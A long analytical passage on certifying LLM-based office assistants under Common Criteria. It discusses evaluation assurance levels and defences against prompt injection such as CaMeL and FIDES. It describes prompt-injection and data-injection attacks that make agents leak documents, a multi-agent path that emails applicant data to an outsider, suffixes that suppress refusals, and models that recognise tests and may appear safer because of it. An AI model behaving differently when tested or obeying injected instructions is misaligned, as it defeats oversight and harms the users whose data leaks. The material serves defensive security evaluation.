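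The proof depends heavily on the mixture, and it is unclear how well real models fit that description. It also shows that a suitable prompt exists but not how to find it, and it covers only the model itself. A limit on input length, or a mail server that blocks certain files from leaving the company, could stop an attack that the theorem allows. Still, a developer who declares that the model never reveals a password would be claiming more than training is known to achieve, because training can make a behaviour rare in tests without making it impossible to provoke.

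### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A laboratory's results are useful only if the product behaves the same way at the customer's site. Ordinary software can break this assumption too. Volkswagen's diesel engines switched to cleaner settings when their software detected an emissions test, and the cheating came to light in 2015. Engineers had written that function, and researchers later found it in the engine's software. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

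*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind it was reading. A model's score was how often it rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families.

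The exact scores depend on the material. When the real transcripts came from Claude models, every other model tended to rate them as more lifelike, and this authorship effect accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

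*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of each of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, so the distinction is present in that activity even when nobody asks the model about it. Li and colleagues also summarise experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing this internal signal. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that a model can appear safer partly because it recognises the test, but cautions that test recognition is probably several related phenomena rather than one property.

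Developers can look for signs of the problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with real traffic by how often a model called Beam states that it is being tested. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, the one closest to what a security laboratory would do. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is weak reassurance.

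In certification, test recognition casts more doubt on passes than on failures. If an evaluator's email makes the assistant leak the price list, an attacker could probably send the same email, but the assistant may have leaked the list only because it had worked out that nothing real was at stake. If the assistant resists all 10,000 test emails, it may have done so because they looked like test emails, and the limit of 3 in 10,000 would then not apply to an attacker who imitates a real supplier. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Laboratories could also build tests from a customer's real correspondence, although customers may be reluctant to share it.

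### Looking inside the model for design evidence

The experiments with internal signals suggest another way to fill the gap in the specification. Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. If they could identify the mechanism behind a refusal, evaluators might examine it as they examine how a firewall compares port numbers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a single direction, a particular pattern in the model's internal activity, that was closely tied to refusals. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction corresponds to a general tendency to refuse, not to a particular rule such as keeping one password secret.

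A certificate would also need evidence that the mechanism works every time and that attackers cannot bypass it. Common Criteria can require a developer to describe how a product protects itself against bypass. The same study found that adding meaningless text to a harmful request could suppress the refusal direction and make the model comply, so attackers could switch off the mechanism through the ordinary text interface.

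Interpretability methods also have limited coverage. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps behind individual answers of a Claude model and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A developer seeking certification for a firewall could not submit design documents that explained only a quarter of its behaviour.

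Evaluators can still use such findings in attack-based evaluation, where they don't need a complete account. If internal measurements show that the refusal signal is weak for emails in Finnish, an evaluator has a good reason to try attacks in Finnish. The laboratory would need access to the model's weights to take these measurements, and a company that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot provide it.

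### Certifying the data, the training and the model

An evaluator who cannot trace a model to a design might at least examine how it was developed. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) proposed such a scheme in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*. They argue that existing schemes expect a target made up of components with clear, deterministic behaviour, which machine learning does not provide. Randomness is only part of the problem, because developers can often configure a model to give the same output every time for the same input, as ETSI notes, and its behaviour would still be just as hard to list.

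The scheme has three parts, covering the training data, the training process and the finished model. For each part, the certifier defines a property, what to examine and how to collect evidence. Anisetti and colleagues require the definition of a property to include the method for checking it, because researchers have not agreed on what terms such as "robust" mean. A developer who declares a model robust would have to specify which attacks it should withstand and how the evaluator will generate them.

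They tried the scheme on a malware detector, a neural network that uses measurements of a computer's performance to look for malicious programs. The property was robustness against attackers who alter those measurements to hide their malware.

| Part | What the evaluator checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a detection method finds poisoned examples | Pass: it found none |
| Training process | Whether the developers used two techniques that strengthen a model against attack | Fail: they used neither |
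| Finished model | Whether it catches more than 95% of disguised malware | Fail: it caught none |

The detector passed the check on its data and still missed every disguised sample, so checking the data cannot replace attacking the finished model. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the other two checks are still useful because they help explain the result, and they attribute the model's failure to the missing techniques. That is plausible, but they did not retrain the detector with those techniques to see whether it would then pass. The data check also shows only that one method found no poisoned examples, and a skilled attacker may know how to avoid that method.

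Under their proposal, a certifier could issue a certificate for each part or combine the three results by rules set beforehand. If the certificates were separate, a buyer might easily mistake one for the malware detector's training data for a certificate of the whole product. Anisetti and colleagues leave open how to certify applications in which several models work together, such as an assistant with a main model and learned filters. If the assistant's developer had bought the main model from another company, certifying two of the three parts would also depend on training records that only the supplier holds.

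## Which security functions of an AI system can be declared

Before a laboratory can examine the office assistant, its developer has to write a security target. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe the threats to an assistant of this kind. Employees gain nothing by attacking it, because it can reach only what they can already reach themselves. Outsiders can send it emails and calendar invitations, and may want to steal information, send messages in an employee's name, or delete or hide mail. A short security target based on these threats might look like this:

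| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | Mail assistant 3.1: login page, tool layer, mail and file tools, log, two filters, and possibly the language model |
| Threats | An outsider's email makes the assistant leak a document, write to a colleague or delete mail; someone without an account uses the assistant |
| Assumptions | The mail server identifies senders correctly; the company keeps an accurate list of who may read each document |
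| Objectives | Only employees use the assistant; documents reach only people who may read them; administrators can trace every action |

The tool layer is the program that carries out the model's requests, such as "send this message to that address". The developer has to declare functions that meet the objectives. Five candidate functions show how much the possible claims differ.

| Candidate claim | What carries it out | Test |
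|---|---|---|
| Employees must log in before the assistant opens a mailbox | Ordinary code | Request a mailbox without logging in; if it opens, the product fails |
| The assistant logs every tool call | Ordinary code | Call each tool and read the log; one missing entry is a fail |
| The assistant can use only five named tools, and attaches a document only if every recipient may read it | Ordinary code | Send forbidden requests straight to the tool layer; if one goes through, the product fails |
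| The incoming filter blocks emails with harmful instructions | A learned component | Run the filter on fixed sets of harmful and ordinary emails; too many errors on either set is a fail |
| The assistant does not follow instructions found in mail | The model's conduct | One successful attack is a fail, but no number of failed attacks proves the claim |

The evaluator can test the limits on tools by replacing the model with a script that requests every forbidden action. If the tool layer refuses them all, the evaluator no longer has to predict what the model will write. The developer should provide a supported way to swap in the script. Patel warns that evaluators often have to trigger failures on a specially modified build rather than on the product that customers receive.

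The filter is harder to specify. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should state or what a prescribed test would look like. A developer can still create a pass/fail test by choosing a set of malicious emails and a set of legitimate ones, then limiting how many of the first the filter may miss and how many of the second it may block. Both limits are necessary, because a filter that blocked all mail would meet the limit on missed attacks.

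A detector's test result would apply only to attacks like those in the test set. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, a model that detects prompt injections. The model caught 326 of 935 attacks that contained instructions, but none of 108 that planted misleading data instead. Buyers could not have learned from a certificate based on the first set that the model missed the data attacks.

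The claim about conduct is too broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that employees will ask the assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants, so the developer would have to declare which senders' requests the assistant may follow.

JIL's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) Appendix 1*, part of the guidance that European certification bodies share, distinguishes a security function, which is an action the product performs, from a security property, which must always hold. An evaluator can test a function by triggering the action and watching the result. Accepting that a property always holds also requires an argument from the design, and no such argument is available for a trained model.

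### Putting the model inside or outside the boundary

The developer could treat the model as part of the environment rather than the target of evaluation, especially if another company supplies it. The developer might then write into the security target the assumption that the model obeys only the employee. If the certification body accepted this, the laboratory would check the login page and the log but not the price-list attack. Patel notes that one such choice may be reasonable, such as leaving logins to a company's central directory, but that enough of them leave little of substance in an evaluation.

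If the model is inside the boundary, the developer must supply evidence about it. Patel advises developers to name the person who will provide design documents and testing access for each component inside the boundary. A company that rents its model may have nobody to name, and even a company that trains its own model has no design that explains the model's behaviour.

Common Criteria does not require everything inside the target of evaluation (TOE) to be a security function. The parts that the declared functions depend on form the TOE security functionality (TSF). As a compromise, the developer could put the model inside the target but outside the TSF, and make no security claim about it. Evaluators would then attack the complete assistant, and the tool layer would have to enforce its restrictions even when the model requested something harmful. The certificate would still give no assurance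 that the model's summaries are accurate, because a false summary would not violate any declared requirement.

This compromise still needs a fixed product that the laboratory can install, and a model in a supplier's data centre may not meet that condition. Patel notes that customers of cloud services have no configuration of their own to match to the certified one, and that the supplier keeps changing the single configuration they all use.

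ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group responsible for the standard, is studying such cases in a preliminary work item, PWI 25543. Its *Liaison Statement* (2025) lists cloud environments, AI and soft processors (processor designs supplied as code) among the cases that may not fit the idea of a product on the customer's premises. The study covers the gaps and possible remedies, such as redefining the target of evaluation or widening the meaning of "IT product". The group extended the study by six months in September 2025 and again in March 2026. According to its *Liaison Statement* (2026), the work is relevant to the next revision of the standard, so developers cannot rely on a new definition yet.

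### Why a model cannot protect its own rules

A security function is of little use if attackers can avoid it or switch it off. Common Criteria therefore has a family of requirements, security architecture (ADV_ARC), that makes the developer explain how the product protects its own security functions. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) describes these requirements in a guide to an earlier version of the standard.

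In a bypass, an attacker reaches the data by a route that a security function does not cover, such as a second interface without a login. In tampering, the attacker stops the function from working properly. IPA counts harmful input as tampering. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them.

The developer has to show that attackers can neither bypass the security functions nor tamper with them, and that the functions start up in a secure state. The developer also has to confine potentially harmful programs to a limited area. JIL's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC)* quotes the standard's reason for these requirements, which is that without a sound architecture, evaluators would have to examine everything the product does.

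If the developer declares the model itself as the function that distinguishes an employee's instructions from an outsider's, an email that makes the model follow the outsider's instructions is tampering by IPA's definition. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models lack this separation because they receive the system prompt, the employee's request and the outsider's email as one sequence of tokens.

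Developers can mark the email as untrusted, repeat the employee's request after it, or train the model to give it less authority. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures can make attacks harder but generally rely on learned behaviour and provide no firm guarantee. A developer who relies on them cannot show that the function resists tampering. The more promising approach is to treat the model as one of the programs that could do harm, and to use ordinary code to control what its output can cause.

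### Designs that enforce the rules in ordinary code

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their design patterns on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns, all of which limit what an assistant can do.

In the simplest pattern, the action selector, the model translates a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the result. An assistant built this way could open the calendar but not summarise an email. The plan-then-execute pattern is less restrictive. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the manager, the model first fixes two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change what the email says.

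For large numbers of documents, the map-reduce pattern has a separate copy of the model read each file and return only a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the assistant treats the other files. Context minimisation deals with harmful text in the request itself, such as text an employee has pasted from a website. Once the assistant has turned the request into, say, a database query, it removes the request from the model's input.

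The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answer by a name, such as VAR1, and ordinary code replaces the name with the answer only when a tool runs.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this idea by having the privileged model write a complete program. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's latest email, to be sent to the manager. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, the assistant would proceed as follows:

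1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the email, gets a summary and sends it to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

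If the email contains an instruction to forward the price list, the quarantined model may write nonsense in the summary, but it cannot forward the list because the program has no step that opens the file store. An email may influence which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a branch.

Information-flow control builds on the tracking in the last step. A tool layer that checks only attachments would miss a price list the model had copied into a message's text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FIDES, an agent that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.

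Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. If one source is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the price list, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, the readers of a summary of both are

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

Before a tool runs, ordinary code can check two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if it is based on trusted data, and information may be sent only if every recipient is on its list of permitted readers. If an email tricks the model into trying to send a price list to an outsider who is not a permitted reader, the second rule blocks the leak.

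FIDES plans one step at a time, so a single untrusted email in the model's input could block all later actions. It therefore hides untrusted data in variables and queries a quarantined model about them when necessary. For example, an employee might want the assistant to add any meeting proposed in the last three emails to their calendar. The quarantined model first checks whether the emails propose a meeting and returns only yes or no, which is too little to carry an attacker's instruction. If the answer is yes, a second query puts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool.

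### Results on AgentDojo and the loss of usefulness

Researchers often test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark published with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in a simulated office, Slack team chat, bank and travel service. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on the benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column below is the simple average of their results for the four settings. Both columns on completed tasks come from runs without attacks.

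| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Tasks completed, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with rule checks | 0 | 37% | 42% |
| FIDES without rule checks | 21 | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES with rule checks | 0 | 59% | 50% |

The rule checks stopped the attacks in both agents, but they made the ordinary agent much less useful. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness by keeping untrusted text out of the model's input. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8% to 16% with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

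The zeros depend partly on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks. A company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks. The counts also exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues rejected after inspection. In some of these, the attack changed a text without triggering a forbidden action.

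To test CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. GPT-4.1 improved most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still succeed. They switched off CaMeL's security policies, so the results reflect only the separation between program and data.

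CaMeL also reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower on AgentDojo than simple filters and prompt-based defences, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool requests.

A survey of 41 defences, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), found that most cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the data contains. How much this matters depends on the product. Costa and colleagues report that such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but more than 40% of its banking and team chat tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect a mail assistant to lose little by following a fixed plan. FIDES still lost 16 points on the office tasks, but some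 of its failures were mistakes, such as confusing variable names, that better models may make less often.

### What attackers can still do

An attacker can still influence the content of an action that the employee requested. If the employee answers the attacker's email, a hidden instruction in that email may cause the quarantined model to add confidential details to the reply in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant employee who reviews the reply before it is sent could miss them. A rule about who may read the confidential data can block the reply, provided the data is labelled correctly.

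False data, such as a wrong supplier address in an email, can also do harm without containing any instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, attacks with planted data succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal tracking. A stricter setting, which also tracks how data affects the program's decisions, reduced the rate to zero. According to the study, complete policies are much harder to define for real workplaces.

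Without such strict tracking, an agent can leak information through its choice of actions. If it messages the legal department only when a contract contains a certain clause, anyone who sees the message learns that the contract contains that clause. The guarantee for FIDES does not cover this kind of leak, or what an attacker can infer from the timing or size of network traffic.

Combining protected agents can make them vulnerable to prompt injection again. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details over Slack. The first agent fetched the data and the second had it summarised, and the hidden instruction changed neither agent's program. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user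 and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents has such a path if one of its tools returns untrusted data and users can request any sequence of tool calls. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded in their tests of this version, and average task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by only another 3.2 points. Their proof means that two assistants with valid certificates can form an insecure system when one gives the other work.

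A rule is easier to write for a tool that only sends mail than for a shell, a text interface for running programs, because a shell command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts tool calls by a policy, and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that work through a shell. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The study limits these findings to its own adaptations of the two controls.

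Some designs bring a learned component back into the security function. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a second language model derives the policy from the user's task in Progent, and a language model plans the sequence of actions in DRIFT, a similar defence. An evaluator could confirm that the code enforces the policy, but not that the model will always write a suitable one. ROPE, which the study also describes, uses a rule that is easier to declare. It blocks a sensitive tool call if an important value, such as a recipient's address, comes from untrusted content instead of the user.

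### Functional requirements for AI in ISO/IEC 26160

With a design of this kind, the mail assistant's developer can replace the claim about the model's conduct with claims about the tool layer:

> Text from an email cannot add a tool call to the employee's task or determine who receives a message. The assistant sends information only to people who are allowed to read every source the information came from.

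Common Criteria's existing catalogue can accommodate much of this. Developers use its families for access control and for information-flow control (FDP_IFC and FDP_IFF) to declare, for example, what traffic a firewall lets through. The evaluator can test the tool layer with forged requests and read its code. The security target still has to include the assumption that the company labels its documents correctly.

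Learned filters do not fit the catalogue as easily, and standards writers are considering additions. According to ISO, ISO/IEC 26160 adapts the standard's assurance requirements and evaluation steps to AI and "also considers" an extended class of functional requirements for AI. The project grew out of a study of AI evaluation that the working group began in April 2024. The German standards body DIN lists the project's start date as 3 February 2026 on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*. ISO/IEC 26160 is still under development, and ISO's public summary does not list the requirements the class might contain.

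Under the Common Criteria's rules, every extended requirement must be measurable and objective, so that evaluators can demonstrate whether a product meets it. A requirement for the assistant's incoming filter might therefore look like this invented example:

> The filter shall block at least [percentage] of the emails in [set of harmful emails] and no more than [percentage] of those in [set of ordinary emails].

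A protection profile could specify the missing details. The test emails would have to stay secret so that developers could not train their filters on them, but then buyers could not judge whether the emails resembled the attacks they face. "Does not follow instructions found in mail" could not become a requirement in this form unless the profile first defined which instructions the assistant should follow.

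## What each evaluation assurance level would demand of an AI system

The mail assistant's developer also has to choose how deeply the laboratory will examine the declared functions, usually by choosing one of the seven evaluation assurance levels. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines each level as a list of required evidence. The table shows what changes most from level to level.

| Level | Design evidence from the developer | Functional tests | Vulnerability analysis |
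|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | The evaluator tests the product against the description | Search of public sources, then penetration tests |
| EAL2 | Adds a security architecture description and a basic design | The developer tests too, and the evaluator repeats a sample | Also uses the design documents; attackers with basic attack potential |
| EAL3 | Fuller descriptions of interfaces and design | The developer's tests cover the interfaces and the basic design | As EAL2 |
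| EAL4 | Adds a design divided into modules, and the implementation representation (for software, the source code) | As EAL3 | Also uses the implementation representation; enhanced-basic attack potential |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal descriptions and well-structured internals | Tests reach individual modules | Moderate attack potential |
| EAL6 | Adds a formal model of security policies and a map of the whole implementation to the design | Rigorous analysis of coverage | High attack potential |
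| EAL7 | Adds formal descriptions of the interfaces and the high-level design | Tests reach the implementation, and the evaluator confirms all the developer's results | High attack potential |

Each attack potential in the last column is a range of scores on a points scale for the effort an attack needs. ISO published a second edition of Part 5 in April 2026, which keeps the same seven levels. Its foreword, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2026) reproduces, lists only updated terminology and corrected mistakes as the main changes.

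A developer can add requirements to a level or replace them with stricter ones, but cannot leave any out. A company that meets everything in EAL4 except the requirement for the model's implementation therefore cannot claim "EAL4 without the model". It could claim EAL3 and add the EAL4 requirements it meets.

Adding only tougher attack tests to EAL2 is also difficult, because the vulnerability analysis in EAL4 depends on the modular design and the implementation representation. A developer who adds that analysis must supply both or justify their absence.

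### Manuals, design documents and tests

The manuals are the easiest evidence to produce for an AI system. All seven levels set the same two requirements for them, one covering secure installation and the other operation. The assistant's manual would list the model version, the system prompt, the filters and the permitted tools, and include a warning that a customer who rewrites the system prompt no longer has the evaluated configuration.

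The manual must also describe how to keep the product secure after a failure. An administrator can see that a firewall has stopped, but a reply that leaks the price list may look like any other reply. The manual could include instructions to check the tool layer's log, since the model gives no reliable sign of a failure.

The design documents become difficult to write at EAL4, where the developer has to divide the security functions into modules. The Common Criteria handbook describes a module as one or more source files that cannot be split into smaller units that compile. For the assistant's learned mail filter, the developer could describe one module that splits text into tokens and another that performs the calculations, but the weights would remain a single block of numbers. The developer could list the network's layers, but nobody assigned the individual layers tasks that an evaluator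 could check.

The developer has to state the expected results of functional tests. This works for the filter, which either blocks an email or lets it through. If the model writes free text, the developer needs a rule for judging the answers, and if another model applies that rule, the laboratory has to test that model too. Repeated tests may also give different answers unless the developer has switched off the model's randomness, so the developer would have to specify a pass rate for the assistant, such as at least 19 of 20 runs.

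Test coverage is a poor measure for a language model. At EAL3 the developer must show that the tests cover the interfaces, and since the model has only one, a single test email could technically satisfy the requirement. At EAL6 the developer must demonstrate complete testing of every interface, which is impossible when an interface accepts free text. The extra labour at EAL7 would matter less, because a laboratory can rerun thousands of automated tests with little effort.

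### Weights, training code or data as the implementation

From EAL4, the developer has to give the laboratory the implementation representation of the entire TSF, the parts of the product on which the declared functions depend. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) defines this as the least abstract representation of those parts, from which the developer can create them without further design work. A firewall maker submits source code, while the developer of a learned filter could submit the weights, the training code, the training data or all three.

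The laboratory needs the implementation so that it can compare it with the design. In the handbook's example, the design names a login module, and the evaluator checks that the corresponding code authenticates users. Read literally, the requirement to supply the implementation is met by the weights and the program that runs them, because no design decisions remain after training. But if the design lists a function such as "blocks harmful instructions", the evaluator cannot look up the corresponding part of a file of weights.

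The handbook deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. Developers who submit obfuscated source code, which a computer can process but people can hardly follow, must give details of the obfuscation tool so that the evaluator can obtain the readable version. Weights are just as hard to read but have no readable version, so the training code and data are the closest substitute.

EAL4 requires the documentation of development tools to define unambiguously what every statement in the implementation means. The documentation of a C compiler does this for a line of C. Training could be compared to compiling, with the data and training code as the source and the weights as the finished program, but no documentation defines what one email in the training data will do to an email filter.

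Training is also harder to repeat than compiling. It usually starts from random numbers, and large computing clusters may add numbers in a different order each time, so two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. The random numbers also matter for security, because in one of the backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed, the attacker tampers only with them.

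| Evidence | What the laboratory can do with it | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and the program that runs them | Identify the certified model exactly, and attack it with knowledge of its internals | Which weights carry out which function |
| Training code and settings | Review them like other software and look for missing safeguards | What the model learned |
| Training data | Search for planted or confidential examples | How one example changed the model's behaviour |

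Each kind of evidence supports a different check, so a laboratory should ask for all three, along with the random seeds and the software versions. If the filter is small and the developer trained it on its own collection of emails, the laboratory could also retrain it and see whether the new version passes the same tests. Retraining a large language model would cost far too much. A company that adapted a model from a supplier may have only the data from its own final stage of training.

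At EAL6 the developer has to map the whole implementation to the design, and the evaluator checks that nothing in either is missing from the other. For software, evaluators may accept a plausible match between source files and modules, judged from file and folder names. A weights file also has labelled parts, such as numbered layers, so a developer could produce a map that looks complete but shows only where the weights are stored.

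### Configuration control of training data

Common Criteria defines configuration management as identifying the items that make up a product, controlling and recording changes to them, and verifying that they meet their requirements. EAL3 extends this control to the implementation representation, EAL4 to the tracking of security problems, and EAL5 to the development tools. If training data count as part of the implementation, the developer has to control them from EAL3, although the laboratory does not receive the implementation until EAL4.

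For the mail filter, this would mean keeping an exact copy of the training emails and computing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If some of the data come from the web, a list of addresses is not enough, because site owners can change their pages before the developer downloads them. At EAL5 the developer would also have to control the programs that remove duplicates and, on a sensible reading, any model that generated examples and the instructions for the people who label the emails.

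EAL3 also requires controls on who may change the system. A developer can name the programmers who may change the code, but strangers write much of the training data. If the filter learns from emails that customers report as harmful, an attacker with a customer account can contribute to its training data. The developer can control only who admits a batch of reports to the dataset. Configuration control can therefore show that the developer trained the filter on the accepted data, but not that the developer's checks caught every poisoned email.

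At EAL6 the configuration system must automatically identify all the items that a change affects. Such a system can list the files that use a shared function when a programmer edits it, but removing one email from a model's training data could change every weight in the next version.

Privacy can conflict with these records. A person may demand that their emails be deleted from the dataset, and the stored copy would then no longer match its fingerprint. The developer could prepare for this by fingerprinting each email separately and recording any deletion, but after a deletion nobody could reproduce the original training run.

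The other life-cycle requirements need less adaptation. Customers can check a digital signature on the weights file, much as they do for a software update, and inspectors can examine who has access to the training computers.

### What a semi-formal or formal design could be

At EAL5 the developer describes the interfaces and the design semi-formally, meaning in a notation with fixed grammar and defined meaning, such as a state diagram. A formal description uses mathematics. In a sense, a neural network already has one. A small network with one hidden layer computes

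f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where x is the input and the W and b terms contain the weights. Larger networks use longer formulas. The formula specifies the calculation completely, which is more than most software developers can offer. But a formal design also has to state what the calculation should achieve, and for "blocks harmful instructions" nobody has such a statement.

For the tool layer, a developer can write both. Suppose the code follows the reader rule from FIDES and sends a piece of information m to a person p only if p is on R(m), the list of people permitted to read m. The security policy is that nobody receives information they are not permitted to read. When the assistant starts, it has sent nothing, so the policy holds. Each message must pass the check before it is sent, so no message can break the policy, and the policy still holds after any number of steps. The proof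 holds whatever the model requests, but it assumes that the lists are correct and that all information leaves through the tool layer.

This is the kind of formal model that EAL6 requires, and the tool layer might even suit EAL7. According to the Common Criteria, EAL7 is practical only for products whose security functions are tightly focused and open to extensive formal analysis. Researchers can prove only narrower properties of the AI model itself, such as the collision-avoidance rules that Katz and colleagues verified for small networks, or the fact that slight changes to an image do not alter its classification.

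EAL5 also requires well-structured internals. The developer must explain how the product is divided into modules, how much they depend on each other, and which coding standards the programmers followed. From EAL6 up, the internals must also not be overly complex. Evaluators can measure this by counting the decision points and possible paths in the code. A language model could appear simple by this measure, because its program performs nearly the same multiplications for every input.

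The handbook acknowledges that its criteria come mainly from procedural software. For other technologies, evaluators should consult the certification body and be open to a developer's own definition if it is plausible. For example, a smart-card developer can use a standard industry measure of complexity. An AI developer could propose one for neural networks. But the requirement is meant to make the security functions easy enough to understand that someone can analyse them completely, and a measure that a large language model passed would not serve that purpose.

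### How high an AI system could go

Evaluators could apply EAL1 to almost any AI system they can install in a fixed version, because they don't need the developer's help. EAL2 requires some design information. Under Common Criteria, it is suitable where access to the developer is limited, but the supplier of a rented model might refuse to provide even a basic design. EAL3 is realistic for a company that trains its own model and keeps good records of the data.

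At EAL4 a developer could hand over the model's weights and claim to have met the requirement to supply the implementation, but the evaluator could not use them to confirm the design. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a developer is likely to reach economically with an existing product line, but a developer who kept no record of the training data would have to train the model again. From EAL5 the model would also need a semi-formal design, which nobody knows how to write for a large language model.

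If the developer keeps the model outside the TSF, the laboratory does not need the model's implementation. The login page, the log and the tool layer could reach EAL4 or higher like other software, provided the developer shows that the model cannot interfere with them. The product's certificate would then show a high level even though the laboratory had not examined the model, its most unpredictable part, at that level.

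### Different levels for the code and the model

A developer who wants to declare both the tool layer and the learned filter as security functions could use multi-assurance evaluation, which the 2022 edition introduced. Each part of the TSF then has its own assurance requirements, and a common set applies to the whole product. The security target has to explain the division. atsec's overview of the new edition lists the affected sections.

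The division comes from a "PP-configuration", so the developer cannot choose it freely. A PP-configuration combines protection profiles or add-on modules, each with its own assurance requirements. For the assistant, one profile might apply EAL4 to the tool layer and another EAL2 to the filter.

Someone would have to write these profiles first. The Common Criteria Users Forum brings together many of the technical communities that do this work. In March 2026, it listed nine of them, including one for biometrics but none for AI in general, and planned to discuss a possible AI community at its April workshop (CCUF, 2026).

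Whether the split is safe depends on how the parts rely on each other. If the filter misses a harmful email, the tool layer still checks who may receive the price list, so evaluating the filter at a lower level adds limited risk. But in a system such as Progent, where a language model writes the policy that the code enforces, the code evaluated at EAL4 would depend on a model that the laboratory had examined less deeply.

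Smart-card makers often have one laboratory evaluate the chip and a second laboratory later evaluate the application that runs on it. Common Criteria calls the chip and application together a composite product. The chip's evaluator prepares a report on the attacks considered, the tests performed and how well the countermeasures worked, so the second laboratory can build on the first evaluation.

A model supplier could provide a similar report to every company that builds an assistant on its model, which would help with attacks that the first laboratory had already tried. However, an application developer can rely on a chip's declared functions, such as generating random numbers, while a model supplier has few functions to declare. A new system prompt or tool might also allow an attack to succeed that failed in the first evaluation.

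### The application notes in ISO/IEC 26160

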